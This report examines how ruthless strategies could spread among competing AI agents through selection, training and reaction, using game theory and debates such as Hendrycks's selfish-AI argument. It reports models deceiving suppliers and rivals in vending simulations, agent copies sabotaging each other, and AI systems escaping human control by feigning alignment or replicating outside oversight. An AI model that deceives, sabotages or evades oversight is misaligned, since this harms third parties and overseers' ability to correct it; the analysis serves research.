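# How ruthless strategies spread among competing AI agents

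## What it means for a ruthless strategy to spread

AI agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. They read messages, use software, spend money and decide what to do next. Most now run on language models, which are neural networks that produce text. Different owners give them different aims, so agents that share a market or a computer can end up competing. Game theorists, economists and AI safety researchers have asked whether such competition makes agents more ruthless, and if so how.

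In September 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI models by giving them businesses to run, had Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 compete by each running a simulated vending machine at the same location. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with $10,530 on average, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models also deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for, and Grok 4.7 also lied to its rivals. In a run on its own, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had.

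The winner and the losers all cheated. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied according to Andon Labs, made more than any of them when each model ran a machine alone, with $15,515 against $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol. So these results don't show whether lying made a model more money, or whether any model picked up the habit from competing.

In this report, a ruthless strategy is one that gains at others' expense by defecting (breaking off cooperation to take more for oneself), deceiving, threatening or sabotaging. Charging less than a rival hurts the rival but does not count. Andon Labs similarly treats asking a supplier for a low price as ordinary negotiation, and inventing a price history to get one as lying. The term applies to such conduct whether or not the agent acts out of malice.

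### Selection, training and reaction

Suppose that lying to suppliers did pay. It could become more common by three routes.

One way a ruthless strategy can spread is by selection. For example, vending-machine owners see that an agent that lies earns more, and they replace their honest agents with it. The share of lying agents in the market grows even though no agent changes its behavior. To show selection, a researcher has to follow a population of agents over time and find that the ruthless share grows, that it grows because ruthless agents earn more, and that it grows more than chance would explain.

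Training changes the agent itself. A developer rewards a model for a high final balance and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what the network does, so that whatever raised the balance becomes more likely next time. If lying raised the balance, the model lies more. Evidence that training spread a strategy comes from comparing the same model before and after training, ideally alongside a copy trained for another goal and in situations that the training did not include.

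In reaction, an agent changes its behavior partway through an interaction because of what another agent did, while its parameters and instructions stay the same. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a clear example in which researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately impeding them and began to sabotage each other, without any retraining. A convincing test of reaction needs a comparison run in which the rival behaves well and the agent stays peaceful. Reaction is also limited, because a new copy of the agent starts without the hostility unless it inherits the old one's notes.

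*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "selection pressures" for both training and selection. The two are worth separating because they have different effects. Replacing one model with another changes the market without changing either model, whereas a trained model keeps its new behavior wherever its owner deploys it.

Agents that turn ruthless together may share a disposition they had from the start, rather than having picked up the strategy from one another. Copies of the same model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic had agents play a repeated game of cooperation and defection, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. Evidence of spread therefore needs to show that some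 agents were ruthless first and others became ruthless later.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the theory starts from one small game. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, used the customary payoffs in their work on language models:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
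|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore better whatever the other does, but if both players defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call a situation a social dilemma when each agent does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates.

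The pair's combined earnings fall with every defection, from 6 to 5 to 2, but the defector increases its own share. Studies of ruthlessness therefore have to distinguish total payoff, which is what an agent earns, from relative payoff, which is what it earns compared with its rivals. In a single round against a cooperator, defection raises both. Over many rounds, where the other side can retaliate, defection can raise an agent's relative payoff while lowering its total payoff. Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o write aggressive and cooperative strategies for matches of 1,000 rounds. With the simplest prompt, the aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points a round against cooperative ones, which averaged 1.55. Two cooperative strategies that met each other got 3.00 apiece, so the aggressive strategies outscored their opponents but earned 30% less than cooperative ones would have in their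 place.

### Three models of selection

The simplest way to turn payoffs into spread is replicator dynamics. It treats the population as very large and lets each strategy grow or shrink according to how its payoff compares with the average:

new share = old share × (payoff of the strategy ÷ average payoff)

Take a population in which 90% cooperate and 10% defect, and let everyone play single rounds against random partners. A cooperator meets another cooperator nine times in ten and earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. A defector earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The average across the population is 2.89, so after one generation the defectors' share is 10% × 4.6 ÷ 2.89, or about 16%. Repeating the step gives this:

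| Generation | Share of defectors | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.52 | 4.36 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 52% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 8 | 99% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Defectors earn more than cooperators in every row, so their share of the population keeps growing, even though this lowers everyone's payoff, including their own. The average payoff falls from 3, when everyone cooperated, towards 1. By the end, defectors earn about a third of what the cooperators they displaced used to earn. Nothing in the process corrects this, because the rule compares strategies only with each other at the same moment, not with how well the population did earlier.

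The growth of a strategy that starts out rare, like the defectors' here, is called an invasion. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies the same kind of question in language models by applying replicator dynamics to agents running on Kimi-K2, initially split equally among three types with different objectives.

Replicator dynamics leaves out luck, which matters a great deal when there are only a dozen agents. The Moran process puts it back. In the version that Willis and colleagues ran, twelve agents each play a match against every other. The program then picks one agent to copy, with a chance in proportion to its total payoff, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random:

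chance of being copied = agent's payoff ÷ sum of all agents' payoffs

Then the twelve agents play again. Since there are no mutations, a strategy that loses its last agent cannot return, and eventually every agent has the same strategy, which is called fixation. In one run shown in the paper, a group of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents became entirely aggressive after 29 replacements.

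Chance alone will also produce fixation. If all strategies earned the same, each of the twelve original agents would be equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole final population, so a strategy that starts with eight of the twelve would take over in 67% of runs. A strategy's chance of taking over by luck, which equals its starting share, is called the neutral benchmark. A strategy has an advantage only if it takes over more often than this.

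For a single defector among eleven cooperators in the one-round game, the benchmark is one in twelve, or 8.3%. In the Moran process with the payoffs above, the defector has a 47% chance of taking over. It dies out more often than not, despite earning nearly twice as much as anyone else at the start. Selection still favours it heavily, because its chance of taking over is more than five times the benchmark.

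Some high takeover rates are close to what chance would produce from the starting numbers. Willis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies, written with the simplest prompt and starting with eight of the twelve agents, took over in 66% of 100 runs, against a benchmark of 67%. From an equal start of four agents each, the same strategies won only 14% of runs against a benchmark of 33%, a shortfall far too large for luck. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the procedure with newer models and 500 runs per condition. The highest figure there for aggression is 77%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in runs with noise, where each intended move had a 10% chance of flipping into its opposite. Eight of the twelve agents were aggressive at the start, so the result is ten points above the benchmark, a real but modest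 advantage. *Not a Monolith* (2026) uses the same payoffs, population size and starting mixes for Chinese models, so the same benchmarks apply.

The last of the three models, the Fermi imitation rule, describes copying between individuals. One agent looks at another and compares earnings. The more the other earns, the likelier the first is to adopt its strategy:

chance that A copies B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (B's payoff − A's payoff)))

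The number β sets how strongly earnings affect whether one agent copies another. At β = 0, the chance of copying is 50% whatever the earnings. At β = 1, a cooperator earning 2.7 who is compared with a defector earning 4.6 has an 87% chance of switching to defection, while the defector has a 13% chance of switching to cooperation. At β = 0.1, the cooperator's chance drops to 55%. Under this rule, agents therefore sometimes copy someone who is doing worse.

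The Fermi rule depends on the difference between two payoffs and the Moran process on their ratio, so the choice between them can change the results. If every agent gets a flat bonus of 10 points a round, the Fermi rule behaves exactly as before. In the Moran process, the lone defector goes from earning 1.8 times as much as a cooperator to 1.2 times as much, which weakens selection.

### Who selects among language-model agents

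All three models come from the study of populations that reproduce or imitate, which language-model agents seldom do on their own initiative. To create an agent, a developer first trains a model. An operator then writes a prompt, the instructions that the model reads before anything else, and connects the model to scaffolding, the software that runs it in a loop, stores its notes and lets it send messages or make payments. *Agents of Chaos* describes such an agent as a long-running service with a human owner, its own machine, and chat and email accounts. According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their context, scaffolding and underlying model.

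The goal usually comes from the prompt. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office, it told the model that its task was to "generate profits" and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reprints part of these instructions. Willis and colleagues got aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies from the same model by asking for them.

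When a simulation "copies" a successful agent, this mostly represents a person's decision to replace one model or prompt with another that seems to work better. Such changes can be quick because, as Hammond and colleagues note, software is easy to duplicate, and one popular choice can become many identical agents.

People also choose models for reasons that payoff tables leave out, such as price. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, cites billing data from companies that use the payment firm Ramp. In July 2026, Opus 4.8 took 28.0% of their spending on Anthropic's models and Fable 5 took 8.0%, which Willison thinks supports the idea that Fable's cost has made it less popular. Choosing a model for its price can spread ruthlessness. In Andon Labs' solo runs, GPT-6 Sol earned 93% of what GPT-6 Astra did for about an eighth of the fees, $104 a run against $810.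 An owner who switched from Astra to Sol to save money would also replace a model that never lied with one that lies to suppliers. If many owners did so, lying would spread without anyone choosing it, and perhaps without having made any money.

Which result people look at also matters. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the solo version of the test, ranks models by their bank balance at the end of the simulated year, so a model that cheats its suppliers loses no points for it. The choice between total and relative payoff can even reverse which strategies look better. An operator who looked only at its own earnings would have dropped ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies against cooperative opponents, because 2.09 is less than 3.00, but one who looked at which agent had won the match would have kept them.

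## The argument that competition selects for selfish AI systems

An owner who replaces an honest agent with a lying one because the liar earns more is selecting for dishonesty, even if unintentionally. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that many such choices will add up. He expects the most influential AI agents of the future to be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones, because less altruistic agents will outcompete the altruistic ones.

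Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for behavior that helps an AI system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. A system that takes over a worker's job can count. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. Neither example involves deceiving, threatening or sabotaging anyone, so much of what Hendrycks predicts could come true without ruthless strategies spreading.

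### The premises

Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks applies them to web browsers, where Chrome won users from Internet Explorer until Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

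AI agents vary partly because their owners want different things. Hendrycks imagines companies giving agents open-ended goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with constraints such as "don't break the law". In his example, less responsible companies tell their agents "don't get caught breaking the law" instead.

Successful agents can leave descendants in several ways. An operator can copy one exactly, a developer can base the next model on it, and a competitor can imitate it. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something from earlier models, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. AI systems also differ in how successful they are, since people adopt some and abandon others.

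All this is easy to accept, but it leaves open which traits will spread. Hendrycks therefore needs a further premise, that selfish traits raise success. His main reason for it is that selfish agents have more options. An agent willing to break the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can. It may rarely break the law, but it gains an advantage whenever doing so helps it and nobody notices. Hendrycks adds that an agent can spread by merely appearing useful, by being hard to switch off, or by gaining resources and influence.

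The point about options is weaker than it looks, because extra options help an agent most when others can't see that it has them. If others can tell that an agent is able to cheat, they may refuse to deal with it and trade instead with one that can't.

Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary theory for how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

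change in average trait = (covariance of trait and payoff ÷ average payoff) + average change between an agent and its copies

The first term measures selection. In the earlier example, where 10% of agents defect, defectors earn 4.6 and cooperators earn 2.7, so the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (4.6 − 2.7) = 0.171. Dividing by the average payoff of 2.89 gives 0.059, the same rise of about six percentage points as before. The second term, which gives more weight to agents that leave more copies, is zero in this example because the copies are exact. It would be negative if a developer retrained each new version to defect less.

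Lewontin's conditions ensure that some traits will spread. Whether ruthlessness is one of them depends on the sign of the covariance between ruthlessness and fitness, which the conditions alone don't determine.

Hendrycks's evidence that selfishness helps an agent spread comes largely from animals. Male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out. His evidence from AI is less direct: developers moved from programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks that perform better but are much harder to understand. This suggests that competition can make developers give up a safety property, but it does not show that the systems became more deceptive or aggressive.

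Hendrycks's conclusion about how AI systems will treat humans also may not extend to how AI agents treat each other. Cooperation in nature often depends on reciprocity, where individuals return favors, or on kinship. Hendrycks argues that neither will protect humans, who will eventually have little to offer AI systems and are not related to them. But he thinks reciprocity could well emerge among the AI systems themselves. The argument gives much less reason to expect ruthlessness among agents that meet repeatedly and can punish each other.

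Hammond and colleagues argue more cautiously that evolution plausibly favored traits such as vengefulness, dishonesty and aggression in humans, and that training in competitive settings could favor them in AI. They see a particular danger when developers select agents for their performance relative to others, because one agent's loss then becomes another's gain. But they wrote that it was still largely unknown whether this makes agents more prone to conflict than rewarding their absolute performance does.

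They also distinguish selection pressure from competitive pressure. Two agents that cannot adapt may compete forever without either becoming more ruthless. And models can become ruthless without competition, because they learn from text written by humans, who can be vengeful and often mistake a negotiation for a contest over a fixed prize.

### Competition without a villain

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how competition could end in disaster with no single agent responsible. In the story, technology companies sell software that automates management. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. The most automated ones trade with each other faster than humans can follow, and eventually need no human workers. They sell people excellent goods very cheaply, which makes it hard to bring a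 legal case against them. By the time people realize that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the companies are too well defended to stop, and they use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

Critch then varies the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. The ending is the same, because whichever company automates less loses ground. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to continue regardless of who carries out each step. Fixing or shutting down one company would not stop it, since another would take its place. Critch therefore wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve the individual systems.

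Automation with little oversight spreads among the companies, but for most of the story they are not ruthless in the sense of lying to or sabotaging their rivals. It is unclear why a company whose software faithfully served its shareholders would destroy the air they breathe. Possibly each board lets its software act with fewer checks because the other boards are doing so, although all of them would prefer to slow down together. This social dilemma among the boards can exist even when each company's software follows instructions. The story shows a way this could happen but gives no evidence of how likely it is.

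### Breeders and what they can see

The main published reply to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many meek and obedient dogs because people killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where no one is choosing. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself.

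This is a good objection to the claim that selection by itself produces selfishness. But it is less reassuring about competing agents, because breeders get what they select for. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", citing fighting dogs bred to be vicious towards everyone except their guardian. An operator who keeps whichever agent makes the most money is also a breeder. If agents make more money by cheating suppliers, this kind of domestication will produce agents that cheat suppliers.

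Müller, Steels and Szathmáry revived the dispute in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They object that the domestication argument assumes central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its parameters, so users, hobbyists and competitors all do some of the selecting.

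Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners also bred without a central plan. Many breeders with different tastes should make it less likely that one selfish type takes over. This is a fair point where tastes differ, but companies in the same market mostly want the same thing from their agents, which is profit.

Müller and colleagues also expect later selection to undo the developers' work, for instance when platforms favor systems that hold users' attention or evade filters. Boudry replies that the harm would come from human intentions, as with cigarettes designed to be addictive, and not from blind evolution. Boudry may be right about where the blame lies, but the ruthless systems would still spread.

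Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but disagree about how close it is. Müller and colleagues' *Reply to Boudry* (2026) invokes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can apply it.

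### Would buyers or the law prevent it?

Buyers might pay for trustworthy agents. Boudry thinks companies, regulators and consumers already push strongly for obedient, helpful AI, and that deception makes a model less successful because developers retrain models that deceive. In the Price equation, retraining would make the second term negative and could outweigh selection for lying.

But buyers can only reward what they see. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin on breeding: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that lowered its cars' emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Regulators meant to reward clean cars but ended up rewarding cars that passed the test. Ranking agents by their bank balance has the same flaw, because the balance doesn't show how an agent made its money.

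Boudry and Friederich respond that this kind of deception seems to presuppose the selfishness it should explain, because an agent that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish. This objection works against accounts of scheming AI, but selection can favor appearances without any scheming. If people reward answers that they believe to be true, a model can learn to repeat their mistakes without planning to deceive them.

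How much do buyers need to see? Suppose that ruthless conduct would make an agent 25% more likely to be copied, and that owners drop every ruthless agent they catch. If they catch a fraction q of them, ruthlessness spreads only while

1.25 × (1 − q) > 1

which means while q is below 20%. If ruthlessness raised copying by only 5%, catching about one ruthless agent in twenty would be enough to stop it. Even quite poor monitoring can therefore work when the advantage is small. But the agents that survive may be the ones that hide best, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria, a comparison that Müller and colleagues draw. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models human control in a similar way, as a penalty on the number of copies that an AI system can leave, and notes that a system might escape it by only appearing aligned or by replicating through channels that humans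 do not control.

Another difficulty is that the victim of an agent's misconduct is often someone other than its buyer. Owners have every reason to want an agent that is honest with them, but they may profit if it lies to a supplier or sabotages a competitor, and may prefer not to know. Buyers' demand for trustworthiness does little to protect those third parties unless the agent's reputation affects who will deal with it.

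The law can protect them by changing which behavior is profitable. If a lie earns $1,000 and the authorities catch one lie in ten, a fine above $10,000 makes lying lose money on average. Hendrycks describes agents that make this kind of calculation and risk breaking the law only if the fines do not exceed the profits.

In one version of Critch's story, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose significance. Competition between governments could weaken the law just as competition between companies weakens oversight, but it doesn't have to. Critch cites policy research that found historical precedents for races to the top as well as to the bottom. Müller and colleagues would go much further than fines and, according to the HUN-REN Centre for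 Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete and centralized human control.

### Copying the tactic without the goal

Well-behaved agents might also keep up with ruthless ones by copying strategies that work. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines the idea that for any strategy a badly motivated AI could use to gain influence, people with similar resources and their own AI could use a similar one and gain about as much. The name comes from a proof that the second player cannot have a winning strategy in certain board games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

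Suppose a ruthless vending-machine agent lies, but wins because it reorders stock faster. An honest rival can copy the faster reordering without lying. If most advantages can be copied this way, agents lose little by being honest, and honest agents that start with most of the market should be able to keep most of it.

The assumption directly challenges the most extreme part of Hendrycks's argument, "fitness convergence", in which competition eliminates agents that value anything above their own spread. An agent that cares about something else can still compete as hard as its rivals now and later use what it gains to pursue what it cares about. Its values put it at a disadvantage only to the extent that acting on them requires giving something up while it is still competing.

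Honesty and human oversight sometimes put an AI agent at a disadvantage. An agent that stops to ask its owner for approval is slower than one that doesn't, and the owner may not understand a rival's strategy well enough to approve copying it. Some winning strategies are also harmful. If a ruthless agent wins by lying, an honest agent can't copy its strategy and stay honest.

An agent may also choose not to copy a ruthless strategy when both sides can lose. Suppose two agents have an even chance of winning a market. Either can attack the other's systems, which gives the attacker a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of ruining the market for both. An agent that cares only about winning will attack, since 70% is better than 50%. But suppose an agent values its own victory at 1, a rival's victory at 0.5, because customers still get served, and ruin at 0. Peaceful competition is worth 0.5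 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to this agent and attacking is worth 0.70, so it won't copy the attack even though it could.

But if the agent expects its rival to attack first, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and it does better to strike. Competition has then forced it to copy a ruthless tactic without changing its goal. The rival suffers just as much as it would if the agent wanted to harm it. But if someone secures the systems against attack or attaches a large enough penalty to attacking, this agent will go back to competing peacefully, whereas an agent that wants to harm its rival will look for another way to do it. Researchers cannot tell from a single act of sabotage which kind of agent committed it. They have to change the incentives and see whether the sabotage stops.

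### What the argument leaves to be tested

Whether competition spreads ruthlessness among AI agents is therefore largely an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings. Researchers first need to find out whether ruthless conduct benefits an agent at all when its victims can retaliate or refuse to deal with it, and whether it raises the agent's total payoff or only its payoff relative to its rivals.

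It also matters which agents make up the population. A defector does well among cooperators who never retaliate and badly among those who do.

Finally, someone or something has to choose which agents to copy. An owner comparing bank balances, a developer checking transcripts for lies and an agent imitating a richer neighbor could each choose differently after watching the same competition.

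## Prisoner's dilemma tournaments and extortion strategies

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, defectors spread because their victims cannot retaliate. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds, so a victim can retaliate and defecting may no longer be advantageous.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments to find out which strategies do well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For the first, which he reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), game theorists submitted 14 computer programs. Each program played matches of 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The program with the highest average score won, and programs got no extra points for outscoring an opponent.

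Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won the tournament with an average of 504 points a match, where unbroken mutual cooperation would score 600. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod (1984) pointed out in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that the top eight programs were exactly those that never defected first, leaving aside the last few moves. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the rest averaged 401.

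Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in any match. It defects only after the opponent has defected, so it never collects the 5-point payoff for defecting against a cooperator more often than the opponent does. The program JOSS played the same way, except that it defected 10% of the time after its opponent cooperated. JOSS beat tit-for-tat 241 to 236, but both scores were low because JOSS's defections provoked retaliation that lasted until the end of the match. JOSS still finished well below tit-for-tat in the tournament.

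Axelrod sent this analysis to anyone who wanted to enter a second tournament and got 62 programs from six countries, as he described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Some entrants concluded that they should be forgiving, and others that they should exploit forgiving programs. One of the exploiters, TESTER, defected on the first move to test the opponent's response. If the opponent ever retaliated, TESTER cooperated and then played tit-for-tat, but otherwise it defected every other round. It took a lot of points from the most forgiving programs, but its probing lowered its score against the others so much that it came 46th, while tit-for-tat won again.

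Axelrod then simulated selection for 1,000 generations, letting each program's share of the population grow in proportion to its score, as in replicator dynamics. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that would defect first, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs. As those programs died out, HARRINGTON had fewer to exploit and began to shrink. By generation 1,000 it was extinct too, and tit-for-tat was the most common program and still the fastest growing.

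In this simulation, a ruthless strategy spread by selection for a while, and after 100 generations exploitation appeared to be winning.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repeats, and Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant won 31%. But the field suited tit-for-tat, because many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, most of the top places went to strategies trained by algorithms, which cooperated with each other and appeared to exploit weaker opponents. Borufsen's program placed highest among the original entries, at 16th.

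A tournament like this one favors exploiters more than Axelrod's simulation did, because weak programs stay in the field no matter how badly they do. Exploiting naive agents could likewise stay profitable in a market where new ones keep arriving. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

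### When defection stops paying

Retaliation only deters a player who expects to be there for it. Let *w* be the chance that a match continues for another round. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so its expected total is

5 + w + w² + w³ + … = 5 + w ÷ (1 − w)

A player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat expects 3 ÷ (1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when

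w ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

Alternating between defection and cooperation is a cleverer way to exploit tit-for-tat than constant defection. The player defects, cooperates while taking the punishment, and then defects again, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. The expected total is 5 ÷ (1 − w²), and cooperating every round earns at least as much only when *w* is at least 2/3. Axelrod proved that if neither constant defection nor alternation can invade a population of tit-for-tat players, no strategy can. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat is therefore safe from any single newcomer when the chance of another round is at least two in three.

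The proof assumes that players don't know which round is the last. If they do, both have reason to defect in that round, since no one can punish them afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Tit-for-tat can also invade a population of defectors. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.9, so that a match lasts ten rounds on average. The expected totals are:

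| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat earns** | 30 | 9 |
| **A defector earns** | 14 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat loses every match with a defector, 9 to 14. But if a share *x* of the population plays tit-for-tat and everyone meets at random, a tit-for-tat player earns 30x + 9(1 − x) on average and a defector earns 14x + 10(1 − x). Tit-for-tat earns more when 17x > 1, so it grows once it exceeds 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. In a group of twelve agents, two tit-for-tat players are enough. An even smaller share can grow if tit-for-tat players seek each other out. Axelrod calculated that about 5% of their matches have to be with each other.

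In the earlier example, defectors grew from 10% of a population to 16% in one generation. With the same payoffs, they shrink to 5% if the other 90% play tit-for-tat and matches last ten rounds on average.

Short matches take this protection away:

| Chance of another round | Average rounds per match | Share that tit-for-tat needs before it outgrows defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | It never does |
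| 0.60 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% |

Even in long matches, a peaceful population can become vulnerable to defectors. When everyone cooperates, players who would retaliate earn exactly as much as players who never would, so selection doesn't preserve the willingness to retaliate. When the chance of another round is 0.9, a defector earns 50 from someone who always cooperates. Once more than 44% of a tit-for-tat population has drifted into cooperating unconditionally, a lone defector earns more than the 30 that everyone else gets, and defection can invade again.

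### Extortion

Tit-for-tat's record suggested that ruthlessness doesn't help a player in long matches. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) later showed that a player can force an unequal split of the gains from cooperation.

Their strategies remember only the last round. Four numbers describe such a strategy completely: the chance of cooperating after both players cooperated, after only the opponent defected, after only the player itself defected, and after both defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). One of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), and over a long match it guarantees that

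own payoff − 1 = 3 × (opponent's payoff − 1)

Both sides subtract 1, the payoff each player gets per round if they both always defect. The extortioner's gain above that payoff is three times the opponent's.

Press and Dyson used determinants to prove that one player can enforce this whatever the other does, which is why they called such strategies "zero-determinant". The reason is easier to see in a table. Here, a player's surplus means its payoff minus 1.

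| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | Its surplus minus 3 × the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the opponent defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column shows the change from the extortioner's last move to its chance of cooperating next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. Every entry in the last column is 26 times the third-column entry beside it, so the last column must also average zero, which is the relation above. The opponent's strategy affects how often each row occurs, but the relation holds whatever that strategy is.

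Against an opponent who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. It earns (7 × 3 + 4 × 5) ÷ 11 = 3.73 a round, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, while the opponent earns 21 ÷ 11 = 1.91. If the opponent retaliates by defecting, both players earn less.

Press and Dyson simulated opponents that made small changes to their strategy whenever this raised their score. In every run, the opponent ended up cooperating fully and the extortioner got the largest payoff available to it. An AI agent that learns by trial and error could be exploited in the same way. An opponent that understands the extortion can instead refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing.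 Refusing is pointless if the extortioner will not change its strategy.

People seem to resist extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortioners outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous opponents did, because people withheld cooperation even though it cost them money. The result may not be general, since Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* that extortion can earn more than generosity.

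### Winning matches without taking over

An extortioner never does worse than its opponent in a long match, but it won't necessarily take over a population, because it meets other extortioners as it spreads. Each then plays to earn three times the other's surplus, which both can do only if both surpluses are zero. Two extortioners therefore earn 1 each, as if they had always defected.

In a population of unconditional cooperators, the first extortioner earns 3.73 while everyone else earns about 3, so extortion spreads. As extortioners become common, they meet each other more often and earn only 1 when they do, while cooperators earn 1.91 against them. Extortion stops growing when extortioners make up 4/9 of the population, where both strategies earn about 2.5. Extortion cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players, who earn 3 from one another. Tit-for-tat makes both players' long-run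 payoffs equal, but the extortioner's strategy makes its gain above 1 three times its opponent's, so both must earn 1.

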